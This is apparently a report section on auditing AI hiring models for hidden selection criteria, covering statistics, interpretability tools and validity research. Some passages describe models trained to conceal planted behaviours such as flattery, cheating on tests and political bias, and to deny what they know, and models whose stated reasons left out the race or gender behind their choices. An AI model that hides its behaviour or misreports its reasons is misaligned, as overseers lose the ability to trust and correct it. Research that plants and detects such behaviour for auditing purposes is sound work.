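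Changing one feature and leaving the rest alone can create an applicant who could not exist. Suppose a game lasts 120 seconds and a player takes 0.5 seconds per round, completing 240 rounds. The model subtracts 5 points for each extra 0.1 seconds per round and adds 1 point for every ten rounds completed. If the auditor changes only the time per round, to 0.6 seconds, the score falls by 5 points. But 240 rounds at that speed would take 144 seconds. A real player would complete only 200 rounds and lose another 4 points, so the full penalty for being slower is 9 points.

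The auditor can avoid this by editing the raw log instead of the features computed from it. If the auditor adds 0.1 seconds to every response and runs the log through the vendor's software again, the number of rounds, the averages and any missed deadlines all update together. The auditor still has to use a causal graph to decide whether a slower player would also make fewer mistakes.

Auditors need to take the same care when changing speech. If the auditor slows a 60-second answer to 72 seconds and the software stops processing after 60, it will analyze only the first 50 seconds of the original, and the score may fall because the applicant's last point is missing. The auditor should use shorter answers and check that the transcript stays the same. Changing the words while keeping the same voice is also useful. Rhea and colleagues mention phone-interview software that gave "English competency"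 scores to a candidate who spoke only German or Chinese.

Some combinations of features, such as very slow responses with perfect timing, are possible but so rare that the training data contained nothing like them. The model's score for such an applicant may be almost arbitrary, so before relying on an edited record, the auditor should check that some real players have similar combinations.

Volunteers can provide more realistic pairs. An auditor interested in fatigue could ask people with a fatiguing illness to play the games once on a good day and once on a bad one. Half of them would start on a bad day, because players improve with practice. The difference between a person's two scores then includes every effect of fatigue on their play, even effects on features the auditor had not thought to change.

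## Searching for selection criteria nobody has named

The tests described so far all start from a trait the auditor has named, such as fatigue or depression. But nobody is likely to put a trait like early rising on a questionnaire or mention it in a test resume, even if it raises a candidate's score. To find such traits, the auditor has to look for patterns in the model's scores, inputs or internal calculations, and then work out what each pattern means.

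### Patterns in the inputs and scores

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many measurements by a smaller number of unrecorded variables, called factors. Suppose applicants' typing speed, reaction speed and speaking speed are correlated only because all three depend on one factor. Each measurement's correlation with the factor is its loading, and the correlation between two measurements is the product of their loadings. If typing and reaction speed correlate at 0.48, typing and speaking speed at 0.40, and reaction and speaking speed at 0.30, the loading of typing speed is

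√(0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30) = 0.8,

and the other two are 0.6 and 0.5.

The auditor then estimates where each applicant falls on the factor and compares those estimates with the model's decisions. If the model passes 16% of applicants in the lowest fifth and 36% of the rest, the factor is worth investigating, although the model may be using only one of the three speeds.

Factor analysis misses a trait that affects only one input, such as a blank cursor record. A search for groups with unexpected results can catch it. The auditor predicts each applicant's chance of passing from the employer's stated criteria, then looks for combinations of inputs where the model's results differ from the predictions. Suppose 300 applicants have blank cursor records, and the auditor expects 96 of them to pass based on their qualifications, but only 48 do. Chance would typically move the count by about eight, so a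 shortfall of 48 is unlikely to be due to chance.

A difference between a group's results and what the stated criteria predict is easier to dismiss if the auditor checked thousands of groups to find it. Combinations of three inputs, chosen from 20 yes-or-no inputs, define 9,120 groups. About 456 of them would differ from the prediction at the usual 5% significance level even if the model followed the stated criteria exactly.

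### Comparing a readable copy with real outcomes

An auditor may have a file of past scores but no way to run the model. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, propose fitting two readable models to such a file. A mimic model learns to reproduce the scores, and an outcome model learns to predict what actually happened, such as whether a borrower defaulted. Both have the form

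h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where hᵢ is the contribution of one input and hᵢⱼ is the extra contribution of a pair. The auditor can plot each contribution as a curve and subtract one model's curve from the other's. If employment gaps lower the score but don't predict worse performance, they may be an unintended criterion.

The mimic models recovered what was already known about two police scoring systems. The first is a simple score for the chance that a person stopped in New York has a weapon. It adds 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point for each of two others. The mimic model found these weights and gave zero weight to all other inputs. The second is the Chicago police's shooting-risk score, discussed earlier. The released data contained 16 inputs, and the police said they used eight of them. The mimic model assigned importance only to those eight, and the inputs it ignored included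 race and sex.

The results for COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, were harder to interpret. The mimic model assigned more risk to African Americans and women than the outcome model did, and less to white people and men. Tan and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for such differences. The training data may contain too few people from some groups (only 19% of the COMPAS records were of women), the scoring model may be simpler than the outcome model, or it may use inputs missing from the file. The recorded outcomes may also reflect past discrimination.

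"Distill-and-Compare" proposes a test for missing inputs that uses two readable models: a mimic model trained to reproduce the system's scores, and an outcome model trained to predict what actually happened. If the scoring model uses an input that is absent from the audit data, and that input also predicts the outcome, the two models will tend to make large errors on the same people. The correlation between their errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS, a recidivism risk score, and close to zero for the other three systems tested. The errors could also be correlated because both models are too simple in the same way, but that is less likely for COMPAS because more flexible models were no better at reproducing its scores, with a typical error of about two points on a ten-point scale.

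In hiring, this test could reveal that a vendor's model uses typing rhythm, which the vendor left out of the file, but only if typing rhythm also predicts job performance. If the model favors a file format unrelated to performance, the outcome model predicts just as well without knowing the format, so the errors will not be correlated. The test also can't detect selection on health through inputs already in the file.

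Outcomes are a bigger problem because an employer has performance ratings only for people it hired, so the auditor can't include rejected applicants when comparing the two models. The auditor can still fit a mimic model to all applicants, which shows what the scores depend on but not whether those inputs are related to performance.

### Generating hypotheses automatically

The methods above need inputs that are already in columns. For free text such as cover letters, *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) describes HypotheSAEs, a program that proposes readable explanations for a target variable, which in an audit would be the hiring model's score.

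HypotheSAEs starts with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, learns to rebuild each embedding from a few active features out of a much larger set. Because so few are active in any one text, each feature tends to correspond to a recognisable concept. HypotheSAEs then selects the features that best predict the target variable. Finally, a language model compares texts in which a selected feature is active with texts in which it isn't, and describes the difference.

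The description may fit the feature badly, so Movva and colleagues derive a limit on how much predictive value can be lost. Let S be the difference in the average target variable between texts with and without the feature, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let Ŝ be the same difference for texts that do and don't fit the description. Then

Ŝ ≥ S − δ,

where δ is 1 minus the lower of the description's precision and recall, divided by the share of texts that lack the feature or the share that don't fit the description, whichever is smaller. Precision and recall measure how well the description and the feature pick out the same texts. Suppose S is 0.30, precision and recall are both 0.9, and the feature and description each apply to 5% of texts. Then δ is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11, and the description must retain a difference of at least 0.19.

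Movva and colleagues tested the program on news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Of its 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant on texts it had not used to form them, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. Running the program on 200,000 restaurant reviews cost about $1 and took about 20 minutes. Two of the other methods, which use a language model to label every text, would have cost more than $500 and taken 78 hours.

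They did not test it on hiring, where a pattern may differ from job to job. If a model favours long answers from sales applicants and short ones from warehouse applicants, the two effects can cancel out when the two jobs are analysed together. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step to account for other variables, which in an audit could include the job.

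Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are especially good for discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods work better on known ones. But a sparse autoencoder doesn't produce a complete or unique list of concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the internal activity of language models, changing only the random starting weights. For the largest model, only 30% of features had a close match in the other autoencoder. Even across nine autoencoders for a smaller model, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. An auditor should therefore repeat the search with several random starts, and shouldn't treat a missing concept as evidence that the hiring model ignores it.

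A language model can also propose criteria directly. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated such a search and applied it to seven language models that decided whether to interview candidates for a software engineering job. They had 1,336 applications. The search works as follows:

1. Sort the applications into ten clusters of similar texts and take three from each.
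2. Show these 30 applications, but not the hiring model's decisions, to another language model, and ask what might influence a decision.
3. For each suggestion, write one version of an application that emphasises the concept and one that removes it. Discard the suggestion if the edits also change other things.
4. Give both versions to the hiring model and count how many decisions change in each direction.
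5. Discard any concept that the hiring model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

The significance test in the fourth step depends only on the changed decisions. Suppose emphasising a concept turns 70 rejections into interviews and 30 interviews into rejections. The net gain is 40 interviews, or 3.0% of the 1,336 applications. If the concept had no effect, we would expect about 50 changes in each direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about six times in 100,000. A split of 220 to 180 would give the same net gain, but one at least that uneven would occur by chance nearly 5% of the time.

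The search found that five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names, but their stated reasons didn't include gender or race. QwQ-32B also favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. Earlier researchers had found the gender and race effects in the same applications, but not the preference for Spanish. Most of these effects were between three and five percentage points.

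An auditor looking for unintended criteria should leave out the fifth step. That step discarded geographic proximity, for example, because the models' outputs explicitly discussed it, but an employer may never have meant to select people who live nearby.

The search can't find a criterion that the language model doesn't suggest. In a separate test, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise particular concepts, and the search detected 34 of 40 of these biases. This is good evidence that the search can confirm a concept once it has been suggested, but weaker evidence that the language model will suggest the right concepts. A language model that reads 30 resumes will probably suggest gender and education, but it may not suggest exclamation marks. HypotheSAEs could find a preference for exclamation marks if the embeddings recorded them and there were enough applications,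 so the two methods are worth using together.

### Why a discovered factor does not name itself

An auditor who finds a real pattern can still describe it wrongly, because several descriptions may fit the data equally well. Suppose applicants differ in stamina, H, and caution, C, which are independent and follow bell curves with a variance of 1. A game produces four measurements, ignoring random error:

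x₁ = H

x₂ = C

x₃ = (H + C)/√2

x₄ = (H − C)/√2

Now define two new factors, G₁ = (H + C)/√2 and G₂ = (H − C)/√2. They are also independent and follow bell curves with a variance of 1, and they account for the same measurements:

x₁ = (G₁ + G₂)/√2

x₂ = (G₁ − G₂)/√2

x₃ = G₁

x₄ = G₂

In both descriptions, two measurements each equal a single factor and two mix both factors, so neither description is simpler. An analyst who saw only G₁ and G₂ might reasonably call them conscientiousness and drive.

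Suppose the model's score is

s = 2H = √2 G₁ + √2 G₂.

Two auditors can predict every score exactly and still report different selection criteria. One who describes the applicants by H and C will report that the model selects on stamina, which depends on health, and ignores caution. Another who uses G₁ and G₂ will report that the model weights conscientiousness and drive equally, which an employer would find much easier to defend.

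Statisticians call the change from H and C to G₁ and G₂ a rotation, and any angle of rotation would fit equally well. Varimax, a common method, selects the rotation in which each measurement depends strongly on as few factors as possible. In this example, varimax can't single out a rotation because every angle meets that criterion equally well.

Varimax can recover the real factors under some conditions. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) shows that a key one is leptokurtosis, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a bell curve. The usual measure, kurtosis, is 3 for a bell curve and about 48 for a yes-or-no trait that 2% of applicants have, so varimax may isolate a rare illness even when it can't separate two ordinary aspects of temperament. It also needs more data as the factors get closer to a bell curve. One term in the sample size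 derived in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) is proportional to 1/(kurtosis − 3)², so it increases a hundredfold if kurtosis falls from 4 to 3.1.

More flexible methods have the same problem, and it isn't limited to bell curves. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves this for any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution. There are infinitely many ways to mix them into new factors that have the same joint distribution, with every new factor depending on every old one. Both sets can produce exactly the same observations, so a program given only the observations can't determine which set is real without further assumptions about the data and the method.

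Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images to see how serious this is in practice. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the team found no reliable way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem ignores any special structure in real data, and that such structure might favour the right answer.

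Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that each text contains only a few of the possible concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this assumption doesn't help when two concepts always appear together. If every applicant who mentions rowing also went to a private school, no sparse autoencoder can reliably distinguish the two using those applications alone.

An auditor can resolve some of these ambiguities by collecting data on people. In the stamina example, volunteers could play the game and take a separate stamina test. Scores on a perfectly accurate test would correlate at 1 with H and at only 0.71 with each of G₁ and G₂. Without such evidence, it is safer to describe the factor by the measurements that define it than to call it "drive" or "health".

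### Looking inside the model

If the hiring model is a neural network and the vendor gives access to it, the auditor can also examine its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a trait from the activations. If a probe can predict which applicants have a disability, the activations encode disability. A successful probe is evidence of proxy capacity but not of proxy use, as *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) notes for demographic information in hiring models.

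To test whether the model uses the information, the auditor can remove it from the activations and see whether the decisions change. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this for race and gender in language models that screen resumes. They first gave a model texts that differed in, for example, the race of the person described. The difference between the average activations for the two groups, after rescaling, gave a direction u that represents race. They then changed each activation v to

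v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far the activation extends along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages are 6 and 2, b is 4, so an applicant at 5.5 and an applicant at 2.5 both move to 4. The rest of the activation stays the same.

The experiments used 111 real information technology resumes, with names changed to suggest different races or genders. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, four models with downloadable weights selected Black and white candidates for interviews at rates less than two percentage points apart. When the researchers added Meta's name, location and a description of its culture, all four models became biased, and the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Across all tests, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates.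 An auditor should therefore test a language model with the employer's actual prompt, because a short test prompt can fail to reveal a criterion.

The models' explanations did not help reveal the bias. For one biased setting, Karvonen and Marks read Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on the 63 resumes where changing the candidate's race or gender had changed its decision, and found no mention of either.

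Editing the activations reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test of the four models, and usually to less than one. The edit otherwise changed the models little. In settings where the models had not been biased, their average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. On a general knowledge test, two models lost less than half a point, but the other two lost 1.1 and 3.7 points.

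An intervention can help to identify an ambiguous criterion. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the names with membership of a college alumni group. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. They could have been responding to race or to something else about the colleges, such as their prestige. The researchers then removed the race direction, which they had found using texts unrelated to colleges, and the gap shrank. This is good evidence that race was at least part of the reason, although the direction may also contain other information correlated with race.

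Karvonen and Marks tested only race and gender, not traits such as disability or age. To find a direction for fatigue in the same way, an auditor would need examples from people known to be tired and people known to be rested. Removing one direction can leave traces of the trait elsewhere in the activations, so unchanged scores don't show that the model ignores the trait.

### How well auditors find planted behaviours

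It is hard to measure how well these methods find unknown criteria, because nobody has a full list of what a commercial model selects on. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a behaviour in a model and asking an auditor to find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some always flatter the user, and others subtly favour Russia's interests when they discuss policy.

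The researchers taught half of the models using conversations in which an assistant behaved in the intended way. They taught the other half using synthetic documents, which are invented reports that describe the behaviour. They then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most tests, use one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

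| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus one of three ways of getting the model to continue a text, with prompts the agent wrote | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same three, with a second language model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat, plus results from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to activations intended to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

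Several tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it. Agents often didn't use a good tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Agents also followed false leads from noisy tools. Sometimes the agent saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about competitive programming, but the agents went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

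The gap may narrow as agents improve, but it is a reason to judge an auditing tool by how often people or agents reach the right answer with it, not just by whether the answer appears somewhere in its output.

How the models learned their behaviour made a large difference. Agents found the behaviours of models taught from documents, with the weaker training against confession, in 51.3% of runs, averaged over the tools. This fell to 22.2% for models taught by demonstration with the stronger training, and for these models no tool raised success by more than 2.1 points over chat alone. A matching model also learns from examples, which suggests its criteria may be among the harder ones to find.

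The comparison with hiring models is loose, though, because AuditBench's best tools work by getting conversational models to write revealing text, and a classifier that turns game results into a number can't write anything. The same problem applies to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, in which Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained chat models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Their most effective methods included writing the start of a confession and letting the model complete it.

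Hiring models should be easier to audit in one respect, because developers don't normally train them to conceal their criteria, but they may be harder to audit in others. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviours may leave clearer traces than ones that arise by accident. Many of the planted behaviours are also obvious in a single conversation once the auditor knows where to look, whereas a preference for early risers may appear only as a small difference in averages over thousands of applicants.

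### How much data a search needs

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a trait that lowers the selection rate from 36% to 16%, as in the earlier example of a health condition. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates. The value of z₁ depends on how strict the significance test is, and z₂ depends on its power, the chance of detecting a real difference. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, so

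n = 2.80² × (0.1344 + 0.2304) / 0.04 ≈ 72.

If the auditor tests 200 traits that have no effect, about ten will appear significant at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05/200 = 0.00025. That raises z₁ to 3.66 and n to about 185. Testing 200 traits therefore takes about two and a half times as many people as testing one.

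| Selection rates | People per group, one trait | People per group, 200 traits |
|---|---|---|
| 16% and 36% | 72 | 185 |
| 33% and 36% | about 3,900 | about 10,200 |

Small effects take many more applications to detect than large ones. Arcuschin and colleagues found differences of mostly three to five points, and they could detect them with 1,336 applications only because they compared two versions of each. An auditor who can't edit a trait in an application has to compare different people, who vary in many other ways.

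Detecting the effect of a rare trait also requires many applicants. Suppose 2% of applicants have a trait that lowers their selection rate from 36% to 16%. An auditor testing 200 traits needs about 71 people with that trait to detect the effect, even when everyone else serves as the comparison group, which means about 3,500 applicants in total. The list of 200 must include every trait the auditor tried, including groups and factors that looked unpromising and were left out of the report.

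The measured size of an effect can be unreliable even when the effect passes a strict test. Suppose a trait lowers the selection rate from 36% to 31%, and the auditor has 185 people in each group. A search over 200 traits, corrected for multiple comparisons, would detect this effect less than 1% of the time. To pass the corrected test, the observed difference would have to be at least 18 percentage points, more than three times the true difference.

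The auditor should confirm every discovery on fresh data. Before looking at the new applicants, the auditor writes down the trait, how to measure it, and whether it should raise or lower the score. If the search produced ten candidate traits, the correction for multiple testing only has to cover ten tests, and 122 new people per group are enough to detect a fall from 36% to 16% with 80% power. The new data should come from the same version of the model and exclude everyone in the search, even those who applied again. If the auditor can add the trait to an application, they can then use matched pairs to test whether it changes the score.

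## Deciding whether the trait is a job requirement

An auditor who has found an unintended criterion still has to ask whether it predicts good work. Perhaps nobody at a warehouse chose to select for stamina, but if workers with more stamina load more lorries, the employer has a reason to keep the criterion. The employer may also need evidence of this link to defend the model legally as a business necessity.

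In personnel selection, the validity of a score usually means its correlation with job performance. Researchers measure it in two ways. In a concurrent study, they test incumbents and compare the scores with those people's current performance. In a predictive study, they usually test applicants and later measure the performance of those who were hired. Concurrent studies give an answer sooner, and they make up about 80% of the evidence, according to *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

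A valid score can still contain a trait that the job doesn't need. In the earlier score s = T + 2K, T is freedom from fatigue and K is an independent skill. If performance depends only on K, the score's correlation with performance is 2/√5, or 0.89, which most employers would consider very good. Removing T would raise it to 1. The auditor therefore has to check what the trait contributes to the prediction as well as how well the whole score predicts performance.

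### Skill and stamina

Suppose 400 people apply for a job. Half have the skill the job requires, half have stamina, and the two traits are independent. The firm hires anyone who has at least one.

| | Applicants | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| Skill and stamina | 100 | 100 |
| Skill only | 100 | 100 |
| Stamina only | 100 | 100 |
| Neither | 100 | 0 |

The firm hires all 200 applicants with stamina and only 100 of the 200 without it. Two thirds of incumbents therefore have stamina, compared with half of applicants. A classifier trained on equal numbers of incumbents and applicants, with stamina as its only input, scores people with stamina at 0.57 and people without it at 0.40.

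Now suppose the developer trains a model on incumbents alone to predict skill. Of the 200 incumbents with stamina, 100 are skilled. All 100 incumbents without stamina are skilled, because they could not have got the job any other way. The model therefore penalises stamina. The correlation between the two traits is 0 among applicants and −0.5 among incumbents.

Neither result shows whether stamina matters to the job. Both follow from the hiring rule and would be the same whether the work was moving furniture or checking invoices.

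The same hiring rule can make a real requirement look less important than it is. Suppose each trait adds one unit to a worker's hourly output. Among all applicants, stamina would raise average output from 0.5 units to 1.5. Among incumbents, the averages are 1.0 without stamina and 1.5 with it, so stamina seems to be worth half as much as it is. If the firm has recorded skill, the auditor can correct this by comparing skilled incumbents with stamina, who produce 2 units, to those without it, who produce 1. But managers also hire on impressions they never write down, and an auditor can't adjust for those.

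### Range restriction

Range restriction means that the people in a study have a narrower spread of scores than the applicants. It usually lowers the correlation with performance. If r is the correlation among applicants, and u is the standard deviation of scores among the people hired divided by that among applicants, then hiring strictly by score leaves a correlation of

ru / √[1 + r²(u² − 1)].

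Suppose r is 0.30. If the firm hires the top half of applicants by score, u is 0.60 and the correlation among its staff is about 0.19. If it hires the top tenth, u is 0.41 and the correlation is 0.13. An auditor who looked only at staff could dismiss a score that works reasonably well.

Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate r, but they need to know u, which they can't calculate from a concurrent study because it includes no applicants. For decades they took u from predictive studies instead. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, showed that this exaggerated the validity of many tests. The incumbents in a concurrent study were hired on some other basis, such as an interview. If that basis correlates with the new test at 0.5 or less, and the employer hired more than a tenth of applicants, the spread of test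 scores among staff is at least 90% of the spread among applicants. The correction should then raise the validity estimate by about 10% or less, whereas the usual correction for cognitive ability tests had been 42%.

A small correction for range restriction is right for a matching model only until the firm starts hiring with it. After that, the firm selects new staff on the score itself, which can severely restrict the range of scores among them, so an auditor should analyse people hired before and after that date separately.

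The problem in the skill-and-stamina example can also occur when incumbents' scores vary almost as much as applicants' scores. In that example, the standard deviation of stamina falls only from 0.50 among applicants to 0.47 among incumbents, while the correlation between stamina and skill goes from 0 to −0.5. The example is extreme because the firm hired on those two traits alone and never made a mistake, but a real firm that lets one strength make up for another will produce a weaker version of the same pattern.

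### Contaminated ratings

Many validity studies measure performance by supervisors' ratings, which are not very consistent. Sackett and colleagues cite average reliabilities of 0.46 for managerial jobs and 0.61 for others, where 1 means perfect agreement between raters. Researchers correct for random disagreement by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.60, an observed correlation of 0.16 becomes 0.21.

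Contamination is a different problem because it pushes ratings in a consistent direction. Suppose a supervisor's rating is the sum of the quality of a person's work and how likeable the supervisor finds them, and that the two are independent with equal variance. A trait that correlates at 0.4 with likeability and not at all with quality will correlate at 0.4/√2, or 0.28, with the rating. The usual correction for unreliability would raise that to 0.37. Adding a second supervisor's rating doesn't help if both supervisors like the same people.

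Attendance is harder to judge because for some jobs it is part of the work. A receptionist who is away leaves the desk empty, but an analyst who misses three weeks for medical treatment may still finish every report that year. If the analyst's manager lowers her rating for the absence, a model trained on such ratings can learn to penalise signs of illness, and a validity study that uses the same ratings won't reveal the problem.

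An auditor should therefore ask for the rating form and its instructions, though these may not exist. Sackett and colleagues complain that published studies often describe performance only as, for example, a composite of eight items, so a reader can't tell whether the items covered the work itself, helpfulness to colleagues or misconduct.

Scherer, King and Mrkonich argue in *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* that a hiring model's validity should depend on whether it reflects the essential and important functions of the job, identified by a job analysis (a systematic study of what the work involves). The employer can then directly measure how well people perform those functions. In US military research in the 1980s, trained observers watched soldiers do tasks such as repairing a broken radio and checked off each step. This method leaves little room for likeability to affect the score. But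 it measures what people can do when trying hard for a short time, and an ordinary week of work may be more informative about traits like stamina or conscientiousness.

### How well personality predicts performance

If the unintended criterion is an aspect of temperament, decades of research help show whether it matters to job performance. The table gives Sackett and colleagues' average correlations between temperament and overall job performance, corrected for unreliable ratings. The last column is for questionnaires that ask how people behave at work instead of in general.

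| Trait | All questionnaires | Work-specific questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Extraversion | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Emotional stability (low neuroticism) | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Openness | 0.06 | 0.12 |

For comparison, the figure is 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, 0.40 for job knowledge tests, and 0.33 for samples of the actual work. A much-cited 1998 summary had put conscientiousness at 0.31.

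A correlation of 0.21 helps little in judging individuals. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the more conscientious of two random applicants will be the better worker about 57% of the time, compared with 64% for the one who scores higher in a structured interview.

Defenders of personality testing can reply that small advantages add up over many hires. An employer that takes the top tenth of applicants on a score with a validity of 0.21 gets staff who perform, on average, 0.37 standard deviations better than random hires. Personality questionnaires are also available off the shelf and, unlike job knowledge tests, work for applicants with no experience. Black and white Americans have almost the same average scores for conscientiousness, whereas their average scores on cognitive ability tests differ by 0.79 standard deviations.

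One argument against treating conscientiousness as a job requirement is that its validity varies widely between settings. For general conscientiousness questionnaires, Sackett and colleagues estimate that validity is 0.02 or lower in about a tenth of settings. Published estimates may also be too high. Kepes and McDaniel (2015), in *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance*, reanalysed the largest collection of data on this trait and found that validity had been overestimated by about 0.06, mainly because journals had left out small effects. And conscientiousness may add little to what an employer already knows. When Sackett and colleagues combined it with five other measures, including structured interviews and integrity tests, the combination that predicted performance best gave it a weight of −0.04, which is practically zero.

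Applicants also have much more reason to fake their answers than incumbents in a research study do. *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues) compared honest and motivated respondents in 80 paired samples. Validity among motivated respondents was 64% to 72% of that among honest ones, depending on the trait. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues) found a bigger drop in matched samples, from 0.27 to 0.12, and a smaller one in unmatched samples, from 0.17 to 0.13.

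*Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* (2025) provides some contrary evidence. It found no significant difference between existing and applicant groups at two financial institutions, even though the applicants showed signs of managing their image. But those people were consumers, not job-seekers, and two local studies can't outweigh 80 pairs of samples. Personality questionnaires probably do predict performance among real job applicants, but only about two thirds as well as studies of current employees suggest.

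Faking affects matching models too. If incumbents admit to being untidy and applicants don't, the model will apply weights learned from fairly honest answers to less honest ones.

An employer also can't defend a matching model just by citing the figure for conscientiousness, because that figure comes from questionnaires designed to measure the trait. If a model instead rewards a writing habit that correlates with conscientiousness at 0.3 and has no other connection to performance, the habit's correlation with performance is only about 0.06 (0.3 × 0.21). Sackett and colleagues say their review does not cover game-based tests, recorded video interviews or essays scored by language software, and that they are waiting for enough evidence to compare them.

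### Trying unfamiliar candidates

A firm can only learn about the kinds of people it usually turns away by trying some of them. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested this idea with 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their resumes, and only 10% of the people they interviewed ended up in the job.

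The researchers built two models to choose whom to interview. The standard model learned from past interviews to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. The exploring model started from the same prediction and added a bonus for unfamiliarity:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty.

The uncertainty is larger for applicants whose recorded characteristics are unusual in the training data. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 20% and an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has 15% and 5 points. Their scores are 23.9 and 24.8, so the model selects the less familiar applicant for an interview and learns more from the result. Both models added the outcomes of their choices to their training data as they went.

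| | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those chosen | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share of those chosen who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model's inputs, the Black and Hispanic share of its choices fell to 14%, still above the share among the recruiters' choices.

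The models' hiring rates in the last row are estimates, because nobody knows whether the applicants the company never interviewed would have been hired. For those applicants, Li and colleagues used the results of interviewed applicants with similar records. This would be misleading if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data didn't capture. To check, the researchers compared strict recruiters with much more lenient ones, which was possible because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. If recruiters could spot such weaknesses, the applicants chosen by strict recruiters should have been more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient ones, but they weren't.

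The researchers also looked at applicants who got an interview only because they happened to get a lenient recruiter. Among these, 8.5% of those with high scores from the exploring model were hired, compared with 6.3% of those with low scores. The difference is in the same direction, but the two figures are uncertain enough that it could be due to chance.

The main limitation for an auditor is that "quality" here means getting hired. If the company's interviewers favour people who share their hobbies, both models will learn to favour those people too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that managers' judgments may be biased. Of nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data, only 296 had performance ratings. Among those the researchers could analyse, neither model's score had a statistically significant relationship with getting a top rating.

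The experiment is good evidence that past hiring had given the company too narrow a picture of whom it would want to hire, but it provides little evidence about who does the job well. Exploration also helps with a latent trait only if the trait makes an applicant's record look unusual, as a long illness might.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The most convincing evidence would come from following applicants whom the firm hired without regard to the score or the trait:

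1. Run the model on every applicant, but hide the scores from everyone who hires or supervises them.
2. Reject applicants who lack something the job analysis shows to be essential, such as a licence.
3. Hire some of the remaining applicants at random.
4. Measure their performance after a fixed period, using measures chosen in advance, and record who has left and why.
5. Test whether the trait predicts performance, and whether the score predicts it less well once the trait's contribution is removed.

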